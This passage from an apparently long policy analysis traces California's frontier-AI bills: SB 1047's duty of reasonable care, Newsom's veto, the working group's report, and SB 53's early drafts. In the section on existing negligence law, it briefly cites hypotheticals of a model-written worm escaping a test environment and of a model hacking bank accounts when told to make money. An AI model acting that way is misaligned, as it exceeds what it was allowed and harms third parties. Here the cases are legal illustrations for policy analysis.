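None of the four factors was conclusive, so a developer could do well on one and still lose. For example, a company with the best protocol in the industry could be negligent because it had ignored that protocol when it mattered. The bill also did not limit a court to these four factors, so either side could have cited the state's guidance.

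Each developer would have been compared with very few competitors, because perhaps half a dozen companies were building models of this kind in 2024. The developer of the most powerful model might have had no real equal. Companies that lagged behind would have faced pressure to improve, since every improvement that one company published would have made the others' protocols look worse. But if all the companies had relaxed their protocols together, the comparison could have lowered the standard. A court could still have found the whole group careless, as it can when an entire industry has bad habits, but it would have needed the confidence to overrule everyone with practical experience.

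The fourth consideration was a known weakness of negligence law: fear of being sued can discourage a company from investigating its own risks, since a written record of a danger may later help prove that the company knew about it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that lawmakers could counter this by requiring companies to investigate and by treating a thorough investigation as evidence of care. SB 1047 would have done both. A company would have violated the bill by having no test results, even though incriminating results could still have been used against it.

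### A $200 million model with a lax threshold

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, using well over 10^26 operations. In its protocol, the company commits to extra protection against biological misuse only if the model can guide someone with no scientific training through every step of making a known pathogen without a mistake. In testing, the model guides biology students through most of the steps but fails at one. The company records this honestly, concludes that the model is below its threshold, and releases it with ordinary filters.

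Other companies would have acted sooner. OpenAI, for example, might well have held this model back, because under its 2023 framework a model was high-risk if it gave someone with one introductory biology course enough help to create a biological threat.

The company has kept its word, but it may have broken the law in several ways. If no careful developer would have chosen that threshold, the protocol did not specify protections that amounted to reasonable care, and the company was in breach before training started. The ordinary filters may not have been appropriate safeguards for a model with those test results. If the remaining risk was unreasonable, releasing the model was also illegal.

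Of the four considerations, the company does well on following its protocol, which is the core of what SB 53 would later require, but badly on the protocol's quality and on the comparison with other developers. Its investigation could help either side, because the tests were real and well documented but also showed the company how close the model was. The company would argue that the model failed at a step, that experts disagree about where such thresholds belong, and that its own threshold was a defensible judgment. A court might agree, but the company could not win simply by proving that it had followed its own rules.

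The attorney general's options would have depended on timing. The company would have had to publish its protocol before training, so the state could have objected to the threshold and gone to court before the model existed. The realistic remedy at that stage was an injunction, such as an order to tighten the threshold or not to release the model. An epidemic would certainly count as irreparable injury in court, so the two sides would have argued about how likely one was, with little evidence until the test results came in.

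After the August amendments, section 22606 still allowed the attorney general to sue over any violation. It required harm or imminent risk for the main civil penalties, but not for injunctions. Several of the bill's supporters overstated the effect of the amendments. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, complained that the amended bill could basically be used only "after something really bad happens".

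SB 1047 would have allowed a civil penalty only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", on or after January 1, 2026. The harm would not have had to be a "critical harm" as the bill defined it. If an attacker had used a model to make a pathogen that infected three people, the state could have sought a penalty by showing that the company's violation caused the infections. Without any victims, the state would have had to prove that releasing the model was itself an imminent threat.

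The maximum penalties were still 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation and 30% for any later one, or $20 million and $60 million for this model. The bill did not specify whether a bad protocol and the release that followed it would count as one violation or two. If a court counted two, the company could have owed $80 million.

These sums are small compared with the harms in question, since $20 million is 4% of the smallest amount of damage that could count as a critical harm. Damages would have been the larger threat after a disaster, and section 22606 let the attorney general seek them, along with attorney's fees and any other relief the court thought appropriate. The attorney general could also seek punitive damages under the usual California rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. A company that honestly followed a bad threshold might well have avoided punitive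 damages. It could not have used its terms of service to pass liability on to its customers, because the bill made such clauses void.

### Whether the duty was new

Many of the bill's supporters argued that its central duty already existed. The backers wrote in their summary that developers "already have liability for failing to take reasonable care", and Brookings concluded that the bill "largely clarifies" what reasonable care means in frontier development. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, told Marcus much the same, adding that clarifying the duty is useful because the law can't deter people who don't know it applies to them. By contrast, an article in Tech Policy Press credited the February version with "for the first time establishing a duty of care within the AI industry".

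The supporters were right about the standard of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three cases in which a developer could plausibly be liable under ordinary negligence law, without any AI statute. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes from the test environment. In the second, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal does serious damage with a model that the company released without checking it for misuse.

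The third case is the least certain and the closest to what SB 1047 was about. Courts have disagreed about whether gun manufacturers are liable when someone foreseeably misuses their products, and van der Merwe and colleagues expected states to disagree about AI too. SB 1047 would have settled the question for covered models in California, at least in suits by the attorney general. The developer in the example would have lost what might have been its best defense, that the attacker alone was responsible.

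The bill would also have let the attorney general sue, with the company's full protocol, audit reports and test records at hand. An ordinary negligence case, by contrast, needs an injured person who knows what caused the injury, can prove it and can afford years of litigation. Most such cases settle, so they produce few rulings to guide other developers. Victims would have kept their own right to sue, since the new duties added to existing law without replacing it, and they could have used the published documents too.

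The release ban had no real equivalent in negligence law, which makes a company pay damages when its carelessness injures someone but does not ordinarily stop it from selling a risky product beforehand. Neither did the duties to write a protocol, hire an auditor and report incidents. A company that did none of these things would have been violating SB 1047 from the start, even if it hurt nobody and so owed nothing in negligence.

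Action before harm matters most for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, the threat of damages no longer grows with the harm. SB 1047's penalties were too small to have helped much with this problem, but an injunction or a ban on release works just as well against a company that could never pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues also worried that if liability is the only restraint, the companies most eager to release will be those that wrongly believe their models are safe. The developer in the example makes this mistake. Under SB 1047, it would still have written its own first assessment, but an auditor and the attorney general could have challenged that assessment while there was time to change it.

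Mowshowitz used the supporters' argument to answer the bill's critics, saying that if carelessness on this scale is already illegal, a law against it can't threaten any legitimate business. This is a good answer to the claim that reasonable care was an impossible standard, but a weaker one to complaints about cost and interference. Without the bill, a developer that was confident in its model could release it without an audit, and would have to defend its threshold only if somebody got hurt.

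## September 2024: the veto and its reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, one day before the deadline to sign or veto it. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the dangers were real and that California might have to act alone. He objected to the bill's method for selecting which models to cover, and to the evidence behind it.

### The veto message

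Newsom thought the key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by their actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove at least as dangerous as those the bill covered, so a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom also complained that the bill gave developers the same duties whether or not a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* quotes two reporters who explained that small models sometimes handle electrical grids or medical records, while large ones answer customer service questions.

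This complaint makes sense if the worry is a model making a bad decision, but less so for most of the harms in SB 1047, where an attacker chooses the setting. A model sold for customer service may still explain how to make a pathogen to someone who gets past its filters, so the bill tied developers' duties to the model itself and applied them before release.

Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with a technology "still in its infancy". That was a fair objection to the bill's fixed dollar thresholds. But he did not mention that the bill provided for yearly updates to the compute threshold and the guidance, or that the duty of reasonable care was probably its most adaptable part.

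His last objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which presumably means a study of how quickly models are gaining dangerous abilities. He cited two examples of the evidence he wanted: the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security and his own agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure.

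Newsom conceded that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He wanted severe, clear and enforceable consequences for "bad actors", though he didn't say whether he meant careless developers or people who misuse their models. He also thought a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

In his veto message, Newsom did not mention reasonable care or discuss liability, audits, penalties or open models, and he mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only when summarizing the bill. He came closest to criticizing developers' obligations when he referred to "stringent standards", but his objection was that the standards applied to the wrong systems. A legislator who took the message at face value could have kept the duty of reasonable care and rewritten the bill's scope.

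### Whether a wider bill would have helped

Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. But the large model already has any dangerous abilities the small one gains this way, and SB 1047 would have required the large model's developer to test for them. A specialized model, such as one trained mainly on genetic data, is a better example of what the bill would have missed.

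Wiener could have lowered the threshold, or covered any model with a dangerous ability, whatever its size. The March text had partly done this by including models that performed as well as the largest ones. But either change would have extended the bill to smaller companies and universities, which would have had to test their models or at least find out whether they needed to.

It seems unlikely that Newsom would have signed a bill with a wider scope. On September 17, twelve days before the veto, he told a conference in San Francisco that he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). The law firm Covington quotes him as adding that he was particularly worried about the open-source community. Covering more models would have made that problem worse. After the veto, Nancy Pelosi, the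 former Speaker of the US House, thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although he had just faulted the bill for leaving out their models.

The best evidence about Newsom's reasons is SB 53, which he signed a year later. Like SB 1047, it starts at 10^26 training operations, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Better coverage of small models was therefore not what made SB 53 acceptable to him.

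The objection does not count against the duty itself. If small models are also dangerous, their developers should take care too, as ordinary negligence law already requires. The bill's omission of small models is a reason to pass a second law. It would be a reason to reject the first only if the bill made people less careful, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would. He had signed 17 AI bills in the previous month, many of them about a single problem such as deepfakes, and he did not suggest that those would create a false sense of security.

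### The campaign over liability

Throughout the summer, opponents argued that SB 1047 would make developers liable for what other people did with their models. Newsom did not make this argument in his veto message.

In an August 6 op-ed, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that the bill would hold the original developer liable along with whoever misused the model. She wrote that no developer can predict every use, and that developers would respond by acting defensively. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill required only "reasonable safeguards", not the prevention of all harm. The switch to reasonable care in mid-August strengthened his answer, since negligence law holds people responsible only for dangers they should have foreseen.

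Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, disputed Wiener's claim that the bill created no new liability for startups. It pointed out that software companies usually have contracts with their users, and that courts often bar negligence suits over purely financial losses when a contract exists. This is a fair point about a business whose software fails, but it offers little defense to a developer whose model helps to kill people with whom it has no contract. The firm argued more convincingly that penalties tied to the cost of computing power, and orders to delete a model, went well beyond existing tort law.

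In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) attacked the new standard by asking whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the chance that a third party would use it to cause a critical harm. Under negligence law, it can be. Ralphs could not have eliminated the chance that a pickup would hit one of its parked trucks, and the jury had to decide only whether its driver had been careful enough.

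The Chamber also compared developers to engine makers who would be "automatically liable" for any dangerous car that someone built around their engine. SB 1047 did not impose this kind of strict liability, which applies no matter how careful the maker was. The release ban came closest, but it covered only unreasonable risks. The Chamber's example of a third party fine-tuning a model on weapons data that the original developer never used was stronger, because the original developer would have had to consider that possibility in its testing.

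Members of Congress also opposed the bill, which is unusual for state legislation. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected in a letter that the bill based liability on testing guidance that did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, then urged Newsom to veto it, arguing that developers cannot reasonably be expected to "completely control" what users do (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

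In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice that the bill did not require developers to follow federal guidance, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published some in July anyway. He was right about the bill's text, but Lofgren's underlying worry was harder to answer because no standard test could yet show with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. A court could have applied the duty of reasonable care without such a test, but developers would have found its decision harder to predict.

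OpenAI's letter opposing the bill (2024) barely touched on liability and did not discuss the standard of care. The company argued instead that frontier models raise national security questions that belong to the federal government, and that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That was nearly true, because OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the Board only as examples of work for the federal government. Newsom sided with Wiener on whether California should leave these questions to the federal government.

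The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who used to work on AI at Google. Hinton called the bill "very sensible" and wanted legislation "with real teeth". In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an op-ed that Wiener's office helped to place, Bengio (2024) argued that the bill's demands were light because developers would assess their own risks, but also that society can't let companies "grade their own homework". These claims are consistent only because SB 1047 let someone else challenge a company's assessment, so Bengio was relying on the part of the bill that most worried its opponents.

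### Open models

The liability argument was strongest for open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, explained that these developers have essentially no way to track the changes others make. Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models. This would hurt the smaller companies that build on them. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, made a similar argument.

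Wiener had already made concessions on shutdowns and on expensive fine-tuning, but the original developer remained responsible for cheap tampering. If a developer knows that others can remove its model's safeguards for a few dollars, and that the model without them could help someone make a pathogen, reasonable care may require keeping the weights private.

Bengio more or less accepted this. He wrote that compliance would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, and that nobody can take a model back once it has been released. He thought a democratic process should weigh the risks and benefits of such releases, rather than leaving the decision to the most reckless company.

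Lofgren allowed that the dangers of open models might someday justify such precautions. She thought the evidence so far weighed against them, and cited a July 2024 federal report that recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. In a later letter, House Science Committee Democrats proposed instead to control the physical tools needed to make weapons. They added that a California law could not stop someone from publishing a model in another state. Gandhi answered that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. That would cover Meta, but probably not an anonymous group abroad.

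The two sides largely agreed on what the duty might do to a dangerous open model, but disagreed about how soon such a model would exist. The question of timing is the only part of the liability debate that connects to Newsom's message, since a study of where AI capabilities are heading would help settle it.

### Explanations for the veto

Few people believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill because it was too narrow. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor thought the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and regretted that Newsom's office had not raised its criticisms while there was still time to amend the text.

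Mowshowitz offered other explanations: Newsom feared for the industry, gave in to its lobbyists, or was thinking of a run for president. The first has the most support, because Newsom himself said of AI at the September 17 conference, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that". The bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20% that day.

The evidence that lobbying influenced the veto is circumstantial. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom had described SB 1047 as the kind of bill where much depends on who called last. His veto message shares the phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" with Lofgren's August letter, which suggests that his staff had read it, although officials do reuse such phrases. Fortune (2024) noted that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's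 seat in Congress and might have to run against her daughter. That might explain some of Pelosi's opposition, but there is no evidence that it influenced Newsom.

Newsom vetoed the bill despite public support for it. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, using neutral wording that it worked out with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, found 62% in favor and 25% against. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and several large unions among its supporters (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). But most voters had probably never thought much about the bill, so a veto carried little political risk.

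Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took Newsom at his word and welcomed what he saw as the governor's agreement with the core of the bill. Clark described that core as making developers write meaningful safety policies, with some way of checking that they followed them. His description did not include a court deciding whether a policy was good enough.

### The governor's experts

Newsom commissioned the missing analysis on the day of the veto. The California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that three experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on a study of frontier models' capabilities and risks. The experts were Li, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. Newsom also signed a bill requiring the state's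 emergency services office to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties.

Li was a controversial choice because she had campaigned against SB 1047 less than two months earlier and had recently founded an AI company, World Labs. Mowshowitz took her appointment as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz had won Newsom over, and expected rules about particular uses of AI rather than about frontier models. Wiener was more diplomatic and promised to work with the group in the next legislative session. The California Governor's Office (2025) released the experts' report the following June.

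## March to June 2025: the Joint California Policy Working Group's report

Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, the three experts Newsom appointed on the day of the veto, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on June 17, 2025. The report argued for requiring AI developers to disclose more and letting outsiders check what they disclose. It had a chapter on scope thresholds, which determine who has to obey a law, but said little about who should set capability thresholds and nothing about the duty of reasonable care at the center of SB 1047.

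### The group and its task

The report's lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, Cuéllar's think tank. Two dozen experts reviewed the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and several law professors.

The group's task was to supply the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047. In *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), its three leaders promised to review the latest research on what frontier models could do and what risks they posed. The group relied mainly on an international scientific report by 96 experts led by Bengio. The experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and there was some evidence for each view.

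The draft came out on March 18, when *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) invited public comment. More than 60 people and organizations responded.

The most striking additions to the final version covered events since the draft. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, a capability that would make the models high-risk under its own framework. In May, Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was good enough at cyberattacks to trigger an early warning. Each company had measured its model against a capability threshold it had written itself, and California had no thresholds of its own.

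The group also paid more attention to models that companies use internally and added a discussion of how state and federal rules fit together. By June, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the press release from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom that announced the report, mainly criticized this moratorium.

### Evidence before harm

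Newsom wanted California's rules to rest on evidence. Bommasani and colleagues argued that this didn't require waiting until a model had hurt someone, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. They also counted as evidence simulations, the history of other industries, and tests in which researchers try to make a model misbehave.

The working group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find with a quick search, its marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the instructions are. SB 1047 had applied the same idea by excluding harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get without the model. The group gave no figure for how much added risk justifies a rule, so lawmakers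 still have to decide that.

Developers hold much of the evidence about marginal risk, so the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Lawmakers should draw on developers' knowledge of their own models, but make sure that someone independent can check what they are told.

Tobacco was the group's main example of what happens without verification. By the 1950s strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. In 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements that emphasized uncertainty, and one executive explained that "doubt is our product". The companies lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packs, which regulators required from 1966, and against a South Dakota bill that would have added a skull and crossbones. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts. In 1998 the companies settled with the states, at an estimated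 cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

Some commenters objected that AI companies already publish safety frameworks and test results, and so are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies were. The group replied that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and that it was too early to tell whether they would keep their promises. This answer is good enough, because the comparison requires only that a company knows more than anyone else about its product's dangers and could lose money by disclosing them. The comparison is weaker in another way, because tobacco companies hid results they already had, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model can do and may have no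 test results to publish.

The group also described pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as successes, none of which relied mainly on disclosure. California limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and the federal government has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. The group had reason not to propose similar requirements for AI, because it considered methods for evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc". It hoped disclosure would help lawmakers see whether they needed to go further, but it gave them no test for deciding.

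### Disclosure, outside testing, whistleblowers and incident reports

The group said developers published too little about how they obtain training data, manage risks, protect model weights and test models before release, and about how people use the models afterwards. It took its figures from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani had helped create and which scored 14 developers on what they made public. The developers averaged 47% for describing risks, 31% for describing how they addressed them, and 15% for information about their models' effects in use. The group generally preferred publication to confidential filings, because journalists, academics and citizens often notice harms before governments do.

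The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties nonprofit, liked this approach but wanted companies to publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat the tests, because outsiders learn very little from a "medium" risk rating alone. It also pointed out that companies increasingly release small, frequent updates. Each update may seem too minor to need a new safety report, but together they can change a model considerably. The center suggested requiring reports at regular intervals as well as with major releases.

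It also warned that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. The final version notes that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one to publish subjective judgments. A requirement to publish a list of tests and scores should therefore be easier to defend in court than a requirement to publish a company's opinion on how likely its safeguards are to fail, although the opinion may be more useful to the public.

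Bommasani and colleagues proposed a safe harbor to encourage third-party assessment. It would legally protect researchers who test models in the public interest. Companies' terms of service often prohibited such research, so researchers who found a flaw risked losing access to the model or being sued. They also wanted a system for telling other developers about flaws, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

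The Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the working group's draft left out independent risk assessments before release. In the final version, the working group wanted companies to disclose how much time and access they gave outside testers before release, but it did not propose requiring them to give any. SB 1047 would have gone further by making every covered developer hire an auditor.

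Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report lawbreaking. An employee who reports that the company released a model in violation of its own safety policy may have no protection, because violating a company policy is not necessarily illegal. The group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports of risk more broadly, and perhaps covering contractors, although that would cost companies more. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, pointed out that California already protected people who reported illegal conduct, so a new law should focus on public dangers that broke no law. They also wanted a hotline or another clear reporting channel. A law requiring companies to follow their published policies would by itself protect some of these reports, since violating the policy would then be illegal.

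The last of these proposals was adverse event reporting, a system for telling the government what goes wrong after a model's release. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could report them voluntarily. The agency running the system would share the reports with existing regulators in the relevant field, much as happens in aviation and medicine. The group wanted to start with a short list of harms, so that trivial reports would not bury important ones, and expand the list later.

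Even compulsory reporting systems miss many events, so the group looked for incentives. One idea was to excuse developers from compulsory reporting if they tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This seems unwise, because an incident with a well-tested model may reveal something the tests missed. Incident reports are most useful for accidents that happen often. For the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, the state would need to hear about near misses, such as the theft of a model's weights.

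### Choosing which developers to cover

The group defined a threshold as a rule that puts anyone above a fixed value, such as 10^26 operations of training compute, under closer scrutiny. Under federal banking law, for example, banks with at least $250 billion in assets face stricter supervision. The chapter is therefore about scope thresholds rather than capability thresholds.

A scope threshold can be based on the developer's size, the money or compute used to make the model, the model's capabilities, or its impact on the world. The group's default advice was to choose whichever measure fits the law's purpose. A law meant to protect startups might exempt companies with few employees or little revenue, while a law against misuse might cover models that do well on tests of dangerous skills.

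The group then added three practical criteria. Determination time is when anyone can first know the figure. Measurability is how hard the figure is to calculate and how far people agree on the method. External verifiability is whether someone other than the developer can check it. The group did not rate every measure on every criterion, so most of the entries for company size and dollar cost in this table are inferences:

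| Measure | Determination time | Measurability | External verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff or revenue | Before training | Easy | Possible from company records |
| Training cost in dollars | Estimated before training | Hard to compare between developers | Possible with access to the accounts |
| Training compute | Estimated before training | Fairly authoritative methods exist | Possible for whoever runs or monitors the data center |
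| Capabilities, from test results | After training | Unclear which tests to trust | Possible by repeating the tests |
| Impact, such as number of users | After release | Developers may not know, especially for open models | Possible through companies that host the model |

Under a law like SB 1047, which would have required a protocol before training, a developer can't comply on time if it learns only after training that the law covers its model.

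On verification, Bommasani and colleagues cited an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it applied to them. Such discretion can leave a law with little effect. The group did not extend this argument to capability thresholds, but a similar worry applies if the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

The report cautioned against "generic" measures of a developer's size because DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had shown that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had relatively few employees. A size threshold could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely solves this second problem by combining company size with compute, so a carmaker that never trains a frontier model is not covered. But a small company with a dangerous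 model may still be exempt.

Compute did best on the three practical criteria. *Training Compute Thresholds* had already called it the most suitable metric for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, on much the same grounds. But the group listed several reasons not to use it alone:

- Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text or video, need very different amounts of compute.
- Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less training.
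- Newer models gain ability from inference, the computing they do while working on an answer, which a training total leaves out.
- It is hard to know how to count the compute behind a model that learned from another model's outputs.
- The amount of training reveals nothing about how many people will use a model or what for.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that compute was still a good guide to capability, because when two models use the same amount of computing per answer, the one with more training tends to perform better. They recommended using compute as an inexpensive first filter and adding capability tests, which track risk more closely. The working group also concluded that compute might work best as a first filter. It found thresholds based on risk evaluations and real-world impact promising, but not yet practical enough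 to rely on.

The group's report partly supported Newsom, who had faulted SB 1047 for selecting models by cost and computing power. The group agreed that compute was a poor measure of risk but could not offer a better one that was ready to use.

The group therefore wanted lawmakers to provide a way to replace the metric as well as change the number, a recommendation that MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* quotes from the March draft. If developers shift most of their computing from training to inference, for example, adjusting the 10^26 threshold won't help much, because it will still measure only training. The group pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which by default covers models above 10^25 operations but lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as test results and the number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator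 to risky models below that threshold.

Arnold and Bernardo wanted the group to explain how updates should work. They suggested naming someone competent to make the updates, scheduling regular reviews and writing the law's purpose into the text, so that nobody could stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots. They also claimed that the final version of SB 1047 allowed no updates except for inflation, but they overlooked the yearly updates to its compute figure. The state still could not have switched to a different metric, so the group's advice would have improved the bill. The final report does not propose an agency to make such changes in California.

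### Duty of care, liability and capability thresholds

The group described SB 1047 as a bill that aimed partly at transparency about safety practices and set its threshold by training cost. The description omitted the 10^26 figure and the duty of reasonable care. The report's only reference to a "duty of care" is about a Colorado law on automated decisions.

The report mentions lawsuits more often, mostly as something to avoid. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a computer worm that compromised 5% to 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. He was convicted under a computer crime law, but the weaknesses the worm exploited remained. The group concluded that when legislators do nothing, courts end up in charge and can only react to one case at a time. It also argued that developers with good, independently verified practices would face less risk of being sued, and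 those with suspect practices more.

That argument depends on liability law, because a careless developer has reason to fear a lawsuit only if the law would make it pay damages. The group did not discuss whether it would, particularly when a criminal uses the model to hurt someone else. The tobacco case also supports a more favorable view of litigation than the group took, since lawsuits exposed the companies' deception and made them pay after regulators had failed for decades to do either.

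Weil and Arnold (2025) had raised the problem in April in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The group's draft suggested encouraging insurance to make companies bear the costs of the risks they create. Weil and Arnold answered that a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. They also objected to the lesson the group drew from oil companies. They wrote that the science of climate change has been reasonably clear for decades, but that this has not been enough to change those companies' incentives. A carbon tax would change them by making pollution expensive, and Weil and Arnold saw liability as the closest equivalent for AI.

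Weil and Arnold thought liability was especially suitable for extreme risks, because lawmakers do not have to agree beforehand on how likely a disaster is or which precautions would prevent it. This is an advantage, but damages work least well for the same risks, because a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company. Weil and Arnold proposed new wording for the passages on insurance and oil companies, but the group kept its original wording in both.

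They also warned against protecting developers from lawsuits in exchange for transparency. The final version clarifies that the group's proposed safe harbor is for outside researchers, not developers, and takes no position on proposals to protect developers.

A week after the final report came out, Stein and Harris (2025) complained in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that it had no substantive discussion of liability. Harris had been one of the draft's reviewers. They feared that legislators would take Newsom's enthusiasm for the report as a sign that he would veto another liability bill. The report could have discussed liability, since it covered whistleblowers and incident reports, even if Newsom had asked about models' capabilities and risks and the group was not writing legislation.

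The group said almost as little about who should set capability thresholds. It noted that many companies had published frameworks with thresholds that would trigger safety measures, and it wanted policy to give developers incentives to write such frameworks and follow them. It suggested that these frameworks might lead to an industry consensus on which risks to track and how to measure them, ideally with outside audits to keep the competition fair. Developers would therefore write the first thresholds. The group did not explain what the state should do if developers never agreed on thresholds, or if they agreed on ones that were too lax.

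The group's recommendations would help outsiders find and criticize a lax threshold, such as the one in the $200 million model example, but would not give anyone the power to change it.

### Too cautious or unnecessary

The first reactions to the draft were mostly friendly. CalMatters reported that Wiener, who was considering which recommendations to add to SB 53, praised it, as did the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies. The reception was friendly partly because the group had not argued for or against any particular bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted more specific proposals.

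Stein told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged California to wait and see. This was a little unfair, because the group warned that the opportunity to act might not last, and that delay would be extremely harmful if the most pessimistic experts were right. But the draft left legislators to work out most of the exact requirements for developers.

The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked why California needed more AI regulations when it could apply existing laws in many areas. The working group partly agreed. It thought agencies could use their existing powers to deal with many of the harms that incident reports revealed, though those powers are of little use against dangers the agencies don't know about.

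Anthropic identified a more basic gap in its response to the draft. Frontier AI companies were not required to have a safety and security policy, "even one entirely of their choice", or to publish the tests they ran, and some did neither. Anthropic thought the government could fix this with a light touch, and did not ask the state to judge whether a company's policy was good enough.

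## January to September 2025: how SB 53 was drafted and narrowed

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, two months before the working group published its draft report. At first the bill only declared that the legislature intended to pass safeguards for frontier models that might draw on the group's findings. In July, after the final report came out, Wiener added a duty to publish and follow a safety plan. He loosened that duty in early September, about a week before the final votes.

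### February to May: whistleblowers and public computing

Wiener gave SB 53 real content on February 27 by reviving two parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces every version of the bill. The first, whistleblower protection, would bar AI companies from punishing employees for telling the authorities about a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The second was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, which a state consortium would plan.

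The Senate passed this version 37–0 on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier models, because the bill did not yet require any company to test a model or write a safety plan.

### July: safety plans and capability thresholds

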